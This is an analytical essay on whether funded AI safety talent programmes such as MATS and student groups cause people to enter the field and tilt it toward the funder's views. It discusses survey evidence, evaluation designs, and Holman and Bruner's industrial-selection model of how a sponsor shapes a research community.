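We can also use the 2020 survey to compare what respondents said about student groups with where they had studied. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received the vast majority of the credit that went to groups at the top 15 universities. Rose mentioned the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a place where groups might have room to do much more. Yet Open Philanthropy found that MIT had produced about twice as many respondents per undergraduate as Oxford or Cambridge.

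If student groups caused most of the entry, we would expect the universities with the most influential groups to supply the most people. The MIT example suggests that a university can supply many people to the field without an especially influential group of its own. This evidence is weak, because only about 15 respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, students there are unusually technical, and some may have attended the group at nearby Harvard.

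A funder's effect can also differ from the effects of the programmes it funds. Suppose a woman went through MATS but would have taken a fellowship at ERA if MATS hadn't existed. MATS made no difference to whether she entered the field, and ERA would have made none if she had gone there with MATS as her fallback. Coefficient funds both. If it had funded neither, she might have become a software engineer, so Coefficient could have caused her entry even though neither programme was necessary for it. Adding up the effects of individual programmes would not count her entry.

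The same reasoning can also lower the estimate of the funder's effect. Without Coefficient, another donor might have paid for MATS, or the founders might have run a smaller version. MATS started as a part-time project by Stanford students. To estimate what Coefficient caused, we would have to guess what other people would have built without its grants. I don't know of any serious attempt to do this.

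### What the programmes know about their alumni

The programmes are better placed than the funder to find out what happens to the people they train and the people they reject. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed the published material of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ERA, ARENA and Anthropic's fellowship. The review, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on what participants said.

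Only two of the 17 published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or explain how it calculated the figure. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reported a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

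These could all be accurate, but they only show where people went. A programme that picks the most committed and capable applicants from a large pool will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so the organisers can never know which later steps the course caused. An external assessment of AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest programmes, raised the same doubt about the programme's headline number.

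MATS publishes more than most programmes. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) analysed answers from 72 alumni of the programme's first four cohorts, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. It was probably nearer 78% than either extreme, but people who have left a field tend to ignore its surveys, which could make 78% too high.

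The report also includes a counterfactual question, but about publications rather than entry. In figures that Thomas-Walters criticises, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" could mean a small chance. Another finding was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be mistaking its skill at selection for the effect of its training.

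Willingness to attend MATS unpaid is only indirect evidence that someone would have entered the field without a funded route. A person could want a MATS mentor enough to work unpaid and still have had no chance of finding a comparable mentor elsewhere.

MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done that winter without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, while 13% chose alignment research with a mentor and 21% chose working at a technology company on something other than alignment. So a substantial minority thought they might have done alignment work anyway. But the question covered only one winter, and someone who starts independent research may later give up for lack of money or guidance.

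A newer survey doesn't solve the problem. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni told MATS what they thought the programme had done for them. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented, and that respondents' views about the programme's causal role are "not a controlled estimate".

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there anyway. He also gave examples of people who would not have entered the field otherwise. He said that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the work publicly. The funder may therefore have evidence about premise 2 that outsiders cannot check.

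The field is larger when people enter it sooner. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI safety grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, which is roughly 50% a year. At that rate, the field would be about a fifth larger at any given moment if everyone entered six months earlier. But MATS has reported much less acceleration than that. In its 2024 report, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

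### Designs that would measure the effect

A programme could learn much more by following up the applicants it rejected. Comparing all of them with the people it admitted would be misleading, because the admitted group was stronger to begin with. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the admission line with those just below it. Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are likely to be very similar in ability and commitment, so if those who scored 71 are much more likely to work in AI safety later, the fellowship is probably the reason.

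This works only if scores near the line are noisy enough that chance largely decides which side a person lands on. Some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites a comparison of one senior researcher's earlier and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by only 0.05 on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so many people's ratings moved by a point or more. The senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

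The programmes already have most of the data. They score their applicants, and anyone can check professional networking sites to see whether a person now works at a safety organisation. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome. Programmes would need past applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data this way.

Small cohorts make the effect hard to measure. Suppose a programme compares 30 people just above the line with 30 just below it, and about half of each group ends up in AI safety. Chance could produce a difference of 25 percentage points between the groups, so the programme could detect only a very large effect. With 300 people on each side, the margin falls to about 8 points. Most programmes would have to pool their data to approach that number of people.

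MATS has recently become a better candidate for such a study. It reviewed applications centrally for the first time for its summer 2026 cohort of about 120 fellows. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes a composite score with a cutoff between two stages of selection. However, some applicants below the cutoff advanced by other pathways, and passing it didn't guarantee a place.

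The standard correction for this is to divide the jump in later employment in the field by the jump in the chance of admission, both measured at the line. If crossing the line raises the chance of admission by 50 percentage points and the chance of later working in the field by 10, then admission raises the chance of working in the field by 20 points for people whose admission depended on which side of the line they fell. The correction makes the estimate less precise, so the study needs more applicants.

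Another problem is that some rejected applicants apply again and get in, while others join a different fellowship. MATS recommends tracking returning applicants for a related reason, to separate real improvement from self-selection. If most of the people MATS narrowly rejects then join ERA or LASR Labs, the comparison might find that MATS has almost no effect on entry, even if fellowships as a whole have a large effect. A researcher could partly correct for this by recording which other programmes each applicant attended.

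Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff also reveals little about the best applicants, who would have got in wherever the cutoff was set. Their careers may matter most to the field, but many of them could probably have entered it without help. Researchers could reasonably compare admitted and rejected applicants across a wider range if scores predicted little about what applicants did later. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* offers some evidence of this, reporting that scores failed to predict how engaged the student group's fellows later became. But as a commenter there pointed out, the result covered only students the group had admitted, and scores might still have separated them from those it rejected.

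A lottery among the applicants a programme considers good enough would give a clearer answer. The programme might first admit a few outstanding people directly. Winners and losers of the lottery would differ only by chance, and the result would apply to everyone in the draw. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that applicants far outnumber places, so a popular fellowship could probably fill such a draw.

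When a commenter suggested that MATS try this for one round, Kidd objected that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, so MATS shouldn't give even one cohort's places to slightly weaker fellows. This concern is reasonable if MATS can tell its good applicants apart, but if it can't reliably rank those near the admission cutoff, a lottery among them would weaken the cohort very little.

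Neither design would work well for university groups, the route that respondents named most often, because these groups usually let anyone attend and so have no rejected applicants. By the time somebody applies to MATS, a student group or a book may already have largely persuaded her to enter the field. To measure the effect of the groups, a funder could choose at random which of several similar universities to support first and count how many students from each entered the field. That would take years, and the numbers from any one university would be small.

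All of these designs follow applicants, but the number of jobs also limits entry. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number that 80,000 Hours counted working full-time in the field in 2025. Many of them will compete for the same jobs. Thomas-Walters concludes that a fellowship does not enlarge the field if a fellow gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. Which of the two gets the job still matters for the question of funder influence, because they may have different views about AI.

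## What the programmes select for, and whether they change minds

Suppose two equally able programmers want the last place on a fellowship. One fears that AI will end humanity, and the other simply finds language models fascinating. A programme that looks only at their code is equally likely to pick either, whereas one that prefers the worried applicant makes her view more common in the field. Premises 3 and 4 of the objection are that funded routes sort people by their views or change those views, and that the sorting follows the funder's preferences.

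### Where the applicants come from

Much of the sorting happens before anyone applies. In 2023 MATS advertised to AI safety student groups, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, mentioned it on his YouTube and TikTok channels. MATS's current page on how to get in directs applicants to technical boot camps, 80,000 Hours and the LessWrong forum. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) directs newcomers to BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, and then to jobs at Coefficient's grantees. Someone who follows these recommendations will hear much the same case for worrying about AI from each source. People who find the case silly will presumably lose interest before any programme has to reject them.

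MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and its fellows range from undergraduates to senior policymakers. But people at different career stages can still hold a narrow range of opinions.

### What the funder looks for

Open Philanthropy's call for field-building proposals was broader than a critic might expect. Its examples included a conference for academics and practitioners from AI safety and AI ethics, and a documentary with thoughtful cases for and against the possibility of scheming AI. Open Philanthropy also wanted recruits from outside computer science. But the main purpose was to bring people into work on the risks of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone who considers such AI a fantasy could speak at the conference, but would struggle to design a training programme that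 met the brief.

The funder's wish list for AI governance has a similar slant. In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) described twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply for career grants, including a chip engineer, an information security specialist and an economist who studies growth. Most of the criteria concern skill and seniority, but every profile except one, a Washington policy professional with a record of getting policies changed, also includes an interest or ambition related to the work. None requires a belief that catastrophe is likely, and the aspiring journalist would write about the benefits of AI as well as the risks. The criteria about interests and ambitions select for what people want to work on, which is related to what they believe but not the same.

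Organisers of student groups get closer scrutiny. In the August 2022 post *[AMA] Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*, Bergal and Zabel explained how they chose whom to pay. Bergal's main criteria were truth-seeking and open-mindedness, a strong understanding of the group's topic (or awareness of the gaps in that understanding), enough social skill not to put people off, and genuine care for the group. She had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers assessed directly (60%), and wrote that most applicants met her criteria. Most of the filtering had therefore happened before organisers applied.

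Zabel was more open about preferring people who shared the funder's goals. She worried that generous pay would attract "less-aligned" people. She was happy in principle to fund someone with mercenary motives, since the grants were for work rather than feelings, but she thought people who were emotionally committed to the same goals did better in the long run, and her team couldn't easily check what a student organiser was doing. She hoped to fund few organisers who were only pretending to share those goals.

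This is a stated preference for people who agree with the funder about what matters, and Zabel's reason for it is practical. It doesn't require agreement about how likely disaster is, but the truth-seeking criterion could still favour people who agree on that too. An assessor who thinks the evidence for AI risk is strong may judge a student who read it and was unconvinced to be less truth-seeking than one who read it and changed her degree. On Open Philanthropy's *University Group Funding* form, applicants describe their activities, give the number of engaged members and can name referees. The form has no question about their beliefs, but this gives little protection because beliefs come out in conversation or through referees. Bergal, posting on the EA Forum as abergal (2022), wrote that her team relied heavily on references and on advisers, such as colleagues or staff at organisations it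 worked closely with.

The funder's standards can also persist after its direct involvement ends. Kairos, a field-building organisation, now runs a fellowship for organisers of AI safety groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* said the bar would be similar to that of Open Philanthropy's scheme, with slightly different criteria.

### What gets an applicant into MATS

MATS has become very hard to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7%.

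MATS is open about wanting conviction as well as ability. It says in its guidance that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and that it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to the work and already familiar with AI risk models, rather than people seeking a general career in AI. Most of the current application is not about conviction. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked for an applicant's background, some written answers, two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research then took as many as two more tests, of research taste and technical skill, before mentors saw them.

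An unsigned analysis from May 2026 compares applicants' answers with their results in the summer 2026 round, showing what MATS rewarded in practice. After a language model had removed the weakest applications, MATS scored applicants for empirical research, giving half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. The formula gave no weight to beliefs, but it favoured people already close to the field. An applicant whose experience was distant from the research on offer kept only 60% of her marks for research skills, so she could lose a fifth of the total marks.

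MATS also had applicants rank the risks from AI and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by this score and gives the share of each fifth that at least one mentor ranked as a possible fellow. The last column is derived from those figures.

| Agreement with the reference order | Average score | Ranked by a mentor | Share of everyone ranked |
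|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% | 9% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% | 20% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% | 25% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% | 34% |

Applicants with scores in the highest fifth were four times as likely to be on a mentor's list as those in the lowest. The average score was about 69 among all applicants and 77 among those whom mentors ranked, so the ranked applicants agreed with MATS about AI risks more than applicants as a whole did. This is the most direct evidence for premise 3, and it indicates that selection moderately favoured people who agreed with MATS but did not shut out those who disagreed.

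Agreement may not have caused the tilt. Able, well-read applicants could know which order MATS expects, whatever they privately think, and might have done just as well without the question. The analysis doesn't compare applicants of equal skill. Skill also predicted success better. Compared with an applicant mentors didn't rank, one they did rank had the higher agreement score about 65% of the time and the higher composite score 82% of the time. The 82% is partly automatic, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the mentors. Among empirical applicants who did reach them, the figures were 61% for agreement and 68% for the composite.

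MATS concludes that most of the association with agreement arises before mentors get involved. The numbers don't support this very well, because a fall from 65% to 61% is small and the margins of error overlap. Mentors also favour either applicants who agree with the reference order or something that goes along with agreement.

Contacts seem to help as well. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. These referees may be better at spotting talent for the work. But applicants often meet them through an earlier funded programme, so admission to one programme could improve their chances at the next. The analysis recommends showing reviewers this information more prominently, as a quick way to tell whether an applicant is in the field. The number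 of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed made almost no difference, so MATS was not simply rewarding people for taking many courses.

MATS is considering whether to select more strongly for conviction. Its planning for autumn 2026 included work on "mission-alignment", and one internal memo argued for filtering graduating fellows more aggressively. The analysis recommends keeping the risk-ranking question because it is an effective screen that takes little effort. If MATS gives the score more weight, the tilt will presumably grow.

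Some people in the field have the opposite complaint, that the programme admits too many people who don't care. One prominent critic claimed that half of a cohort couldn't explain, at the end, why AI might be an existential risk. A fellow who attended two cohorts thought this "somewhat true", although he believed most fellows were very concerned. A MATS staff member called the claim incorrect but agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can run machine learning experiments, and thought that was good. These impressions conflict, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody gets in without professing the right beliefs about AI risk.

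### After the fellowship

Later filters are harder to observe. MATS accepted 75% of fellows in one recent cohort for a six-month extension, so that step removed few people. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave promising people two years of support through its Century Fellowship. It expected most of them to move on to important jobs or further grants, from itself or others. It would also consider two more years for fellows who had done good work, so it judged renewal applicants twice.

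Employers seem to be the most selective. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and described hiring as "hyper-selective", with promising candidates unable to enter the field. The obstacles it identified were largely about skill and experience, but familiarity with the field matters too. One grantmaking professional described applying for a job at Coefficient, being rejected for what he thought was a lack of "field signal", and then taking a BlueDot course. He was already interested in the field, but Coefficient's hiring standards gave him a reason to take a course that Coefficient funded.

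Conviction matters most in jobs that involve recruiting others. 80,000 Hours calls dedication to the cause critical for field-builders and names sincere dedication as the one trait that successful ones share. This is sensible advice, since a bored organiser is unlikely to inspire others, but it also means that the people who choose the readings and interview the applicants are probably more convinced than the average researcher.

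A survey of established experts gives some idea of whom the field wanted. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent questions to 54 AI safety experts in 2023 and got 19 replies. Respondents most wanted information security specialists, followed by machine learning academics and promising doctoral students. Most of those who answered a separate question thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improved people's safety work. The organisers warned that they were less likely to know experts who thought the opposite, so the answers may overstate support for this view.

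Programmes also affect what kind of work people do. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows and 300 non-research fellows will train in 2026. The 2,000 may include people who research governance, so these figures don't separate engineers from policy staff. MATS leans further towards technical work. Of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026, 107 had applied to its empirical track, though some had also applied to other tracks.

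Funders may not have wanted this imbalance. Hazell's list includes many lawyers and policy people, and MATS planned to support more governance mentors after its winter 2023–24 cohort. Applicants' own preferences explain part of the imbalance, since three-quarters of MATS applicants chose the empirical track. Kairos found that most participants in its fellowship for group organisers went into research anyway. But a funder's caution can add to the imbalance. abergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, acknowledged that it had a high bar for projects involving contact with policymakers, and recalled only three such grants in the previous year. She feared that clumsy projects might make AI a partisan issue, and doubted that the field had good concrete requests to make of politicians. She also said that people in policy disagreed so much about which projects were good that the choice of advisers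 made a big difference. In that case, a grantmaker's judgement and choice of advisers helped decide what sort of work people could do.

### Whether the programmes change minds

There is much less evidence that the programmes change people's minds. A good test would record participants' beliefs before a course and again some months later, and compare them with those of similar people who didn't take it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the main programmes.

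The closest evidence on whether the programmes change minds is a set of surveys by the organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, they offered to share privately their data on participants' attitudes before and after the first two events, along with a 70-person survey about which arguments had converted people. They gave no results. The post itself includes answers from 61 people connected with the AGI Safety Fundamentals course about what they planned to do next. The great majority intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship, but one would expect this whether the course had persuaded them or they had already decided before taking it.

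The post also analyses a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in general. Those who had thought more about machines as capable as humans were more worried about existential risk and more in favour of safety research. Thinking about the subject may make people worried, which would suggest that courses can persuade people, or worried people may think about it more.

Even a before-and-after survey can mislead if people drop out. Suppose 100 students start a course, 40 of them worried about AI. Of the worried students, 36 finish, but only 24 of the other 60 do. The share who are worried rises from 40% at the start to 60% among those who finish, which looks like persuasion even though nobody has changed their mind. To avoid this error, the organisers would have to compare each finisher's answers with their own earlier ones and try to reach the students who left.

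Accounts of MATS give little reason to think that it converts many fellows. Its staff have repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, which drew less interest than the seminars. The fellow who attended twice recalled a compulsory introductory course before the earlier cohort and none before the later one. If persuasion happens on a large scale, it more likely happens in student groups and introductory courses, where people arrive with weaker opinions. Respondents to Coefficient's 2023 survey also credited those routes far more often than fellowships.

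### When a funder vanishes or changes its mind

Premise 4 would be easier to judge if a funder's preferences changed while everything else stayed the same. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 seems at first to be close to such a case. A large donor disappeared within days for a reason unrelated to AI, the failure of its founder's cryptocurrency exchange.

Entry didn't visibly fall after FTX collapsed. MATS went from accepting a third of its applicants to accepting fewer than one in ten, and the number of people working full-time on AI safety kept growing. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and the surge of interest in AI that followed could easily have hidden a drop in entry. Other funders also remained, above all Coefficient. The Future Fund and Coefficient had both grown out of effective altruism and held similar views about AI, so the episode shows at most that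 the field could survive losing one such donor, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if all of them left.

No one seems to have measured whether the mix of views changed, either. A researcher could still compare people who received their Future Fund money before the collapse with people whose grants the fund had approved but not yet paid. The two groups should be alike apart from timing. If many more of the first group now work in AI safety, the money probably mattered. The numbers would be small, though, and some people in the second group will have found other funders.

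Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 is a purer case of a funder changing its mind. It is well established that it stopped funding some smaller causes, but less certain which ones. Accounts from the time list the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, the possible moral status of digital minds, and the rationality community around LessWrong. Only the last is a major route into AI safety. MATS still recommends LessWrong to applicants, so the route evidently still exists, but there are no figures on whether fewer people now use it. Meanwhile, Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Because the withdrawal affected only the margins of a growing programme, it is a poor test of how the core areas would respond if they lost funding.

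A quieter change of strategy may be more informative. In 2022 Bergal and Zabel announced that they wanted to fund student groups devoted to AI safety, not only to effective altruism. Zabel suspected that people like her favoured the philosophical route into the field because they had taken it themselves. She thought many people would want to prevent human extinction, "no fancy philosophy needed". There were few AI safety student groups at the time, but Kairos now has a fellowship for them, and Bergal has observed that newcomers increasingly encounter AI safety directly.

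Here the funder's preference changed and the pattern of entry then moved the same way, as premise 4 predicts. ChatGPT is again a rival explanation, because it let students discover AI risk for themselves. The experts Justen and colleagues surveyed mostly favoured separate groups for AI safety and effective altruism at the top 20 universities, so the funder may have been following opinion in the field as much as leading it. The new policy probably broadened the mix of entrants, because the funder was now inviting people who didn't share its staff's moral philosophy, although it still sought people worried about AI.

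### Who does the choosing

Programmes can reply to premise 4 that mentors, rather than funders, choose the fellows. At MATS this is largely true of the final decision. MATS selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, a system it calls a "chain of trust". Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and don't need Coefficient's money. If they care mostly about machine learning skill, as several observers believe, they may pull the field towards what companies want, which could differ from what the funder wants.

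But mentors choose only from applicants who pass MATS's central screening, which removed 1,399 of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026. MATS also decides which advisers to consult, and it accepted 27% of prospective mentors for the winter 2026 programme. It described the chain of trust publicly partly to give potential funders confidence in it. This shows that Coefficient can rely on the system to produce fellows it is glad to have funded without interfering in admissions, though it doesn't show that Coefficient does interfere. The defence also doesn't apply to student organisers, because the funder's own staff assessed them.

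Programmes can also reply that the funder supports critics, and there are real examples. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which criticised the field's tight circle of donors. MATS admits some fellows who are indifferent to existential risk, which annoys some of its alumni. 80,000 Hours says that many critics of "mainstream" AI safety have done valuable field-building, though it names none. The criticisms it has in mind include the charge that the field has sped up AI progress, but people who make that charge are often more worried about AI than their colleagues. A stronger example would be a programme knowingly admitting a fellow who had argued publicly, and still believed, that catastrophe from AI is unlikely.

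## How a sponsor can shift a field by selection alone

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a sponsor could shift what a research community believes without changing anyone's mind, by backing people who already hold favourable views or use favourable methods. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. Their example comes from drug research, where the sponsors had something to sell, so it may not carry over to a philanthropy.

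### The antiarrhythmic drugs

By the late 1970s many cardiologists believed that arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) set off most heart attacks, and that suppressing them with drugs would therefore save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make an arrhythmia worse and thought most patients with one needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived.

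Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. This is a surrogate endpoint, a convenient measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Their trials took days or weeks, while a survival trial took years and cost far more.

Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths was unreasonably expensive, and another that Lown's system for grading patients didn't suit research. Researchers who disagreed attended but gave none of the talks on how to measure efficacy. The favoured researchers published many papers with the companies' money, then wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels.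 Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the standard measure of efficacy, even among researchers no company paid.

After Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. They didn't try to win over people who disagreed with them. In 1986, Morganroth was advocating much the same methods as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, so he could truthfully have said that no company had given him his views.

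In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many company-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which makes it hard to believe that they were corrupt.

Holman and Bruner attribute the disaster to three conditions: researchers began with diverse methods, the profession rewarded merit (in practice, output), and companies could choose whom to fund. The history alone can't establish this, because the money might have made Morganroth less willing to rethink his methods without his realizing it. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which funding has no effect on anyone's judgement.

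### The model step by step

The simulation adapts an earlier one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 45% of the time. In the medical case, B is the drug and A is leaving the patient alone. The researchers don't know these rates. In each round, every researcher runs a number of trials, initially between 50 and 100, of whichever treatment she currently thinks is better. She then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

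Each researcher also has a methodological bias. Two cardiologists can give the same drug but count different things as success, so the model draws each researcher's success rate for each treatment from a bell curve centred on the true rate. One researcher's method might make B succeed 52% of the time and A only 49%. More trials would reduce the random error in her results but not the bias, so they would make her more confident in the wrong answer.

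The sponsor wants B to look good. It funds every researcher whose method raises B's success rate by more than 0.03, to above 0.48. This threshold is low enough that some of these researchers would still find A slightly better. The money pays for 20 extra trials a round in one version of the simulation and 100 in another.

The number of people the sponsor can fund depends on how much methods vary. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27% of researchers qualify, which is five or six of the 20. At 0.02, only about one researcher does. If everybody used the same unbiased method, nobody would qualify and industrial selection couldn't begin.

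In each round there is also a 2% chance that a randomly chosen researcher leaves and a newcomer replaces her. The newcomer starts with random beliefs about the two treatments and inherits a method from someone already in the field. The chance of inheriting a particular researcher's method equals that researcher's share of all trials, so researchers who run more trials pass on their methods more often.

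This step gives the sponsor lasting influence. Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, or 1,500 in total, and five of them use methods the sponsor likes. Those five run 375 trials, so they train 25% of newcomers. If the sponsor pays each of them for another 100 trials, they run 875 of 2,000 and train about 44%. The table also shows the share for larger groups. For simplicity, it keeps the departing researcher in the total.

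| Researchers with favoured methods | No funding | 20 extra trials each | 100 extra trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 79% | 88% |

When the favoured group has five members, it accounts for 25% of departures and 44% of arrivals, so on average it grows by about one member for every five people replaced. Newcomers who inherit a favoured method then qualify for funding themselves, so the group trains an even larger share of the next arrivals.

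In the simulations, a wider variety of methods made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment even without a sponsor. Funding lowered that likelihood further, and 100 extra trials lowered it more than 20 did. The general pattern was the same whether researchers had contact with many colleagues or only a few.

Researchers in the model change their minds in response to evidence, not because of who pays them. The sponsor directly changes the mix of methods in the community, which increases the amount of evidence that favours B. That evidence then persuades others, including researchers who never received the sponsor's money.

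### Adding a second funder

Holman and Bruner also added an independent funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation. It supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. When it counted trials that the company had paid for, it made the bias worse, because the company's money made the researchers it sponsored look more deserving. Output starts out evenly spread between 50 and 100 trials, so about half of the unsponsored researchers would qualify. With 20 extra trials from the company, about 90% of the sponsored ones would.

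The community did much better when the independent funder ignored sponsored trials. In practice, many of the company-funded cardiologists also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) questions whether a public funder could ignore sponsored trials, because it would need to know which work industry had paid for, and researchers' disclosures are often unreliable.

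They also object that Holman and Bruner's sponsor knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real company could. In their own simulation, the sponsor can fund any of 100 scientists over 400 rounds, and learns how useful a scientist is only by paying for her work and seeing the result. Half of its decisions are random, because a sponsor that stuck with its first few favourites would often be backing people who had merely been lucky. Even so, the sponsor could often prevent the community from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely, it could move the consensus to the false conclusion.

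Each scientist in this model keeps the same method throughout, so the bias comes entirely from which experiments get funded. The model complements Holman and Bruner's because it suggests that a sponsor could shift opinion before it affected who trained the next generation.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto then added a funder that chose scientists at random. With both funders active, the community usually took longer to agree on the truth than with the random funder alone, and in some runs it never did. But methods had to vary more before the sponsor could win. Suppose the sponsor pays for 30 experiments, of which 44% support the truth, and the random funder pays for 50, of which 55% do. The random funder's experiments raise the overall share supporting the truth from 44% to about 51%, a narrow majority. If more varied methods let the sponsor find 40 scientists whose experiments support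 the truth only 36% of the time, the overall share falls to 47% and the sponsor wins.

They suggest that allocating even some money at random might work better than an independent funder that rewards merit. However, they didn't simulate a merit-based funder, so this comparison is between two models with different rules. They recommend more modelling before anybody adopts the policy, and say their simulation is far simpler than real science.

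Several large funders already use lotteries for other reasons. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation as examples. Most set a minimum standard and draw at random from the proposals that meet it, so a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. The random funder in the simulation had no minimum standard. With one, a sponsor's favourites will be over-represented in the draw if assessors treat a long publication record as a sign of quality.

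### Training and selection in AI safety

Holman and Bruner's account of how newcomers join fits AI safety quite well. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the programme has supported 446 fellows in four years, and its mentors now include people from Apollo Research, which MATS alumni helped found. People who came through a funded route are therefore helping train the next entrants.

A selection process also partly determines how many people a mentor trains. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors who wanted a total of 223 fellows, but it had room for about 80. Twelve advisers, some from grantmaking organisations, rated the mentors and recommended how many fellows each should have. MATS initially kept the advisers anonymous, comparing them to peer reviewers, and said the integrity of the process depended on its own team and "our primary funders". It later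 named some of the advisers.

Unlike the sponsor in the model, MATS took steps to preserve variety. It accepted mentors rated at least 7 out of 10, then chose some rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the research on offer, partly in case its advisers were biased. The process still changed the mix of research areas. Relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied became mentors, compared with applicants working on evaluations or on oversight and control. Nothing published suggests that a funder asked for this change.

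Mentors' opinions may also affect later admissions. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* treats mentors' ratings of current fellows as the right benchmark for choosing future ones. Those ratings cover "mission alignment" as well as skill and knowledge. If MATS adjusts its admissions criteria to predict these ratings, new fellows will increasingly be the kind of people existing mentors rate highly.

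In the model, newcomers learn their methods from a teacher, whereas MATS fellows arrive with opinions of their own. But a sponsor could shift the field even if newcomers learned nothing from their mentors. Suppose every newcomer already has firm views and works only with a mentor who shares them. If mentors of one outlook have 44% of the places rather than 25%, then 44% of the entrants will share that outlook, provided enough such people apply, even though all of them selected themselves. The effect depends on places being scarce, and it shrinks if people who miss out can easily enter the field another way.

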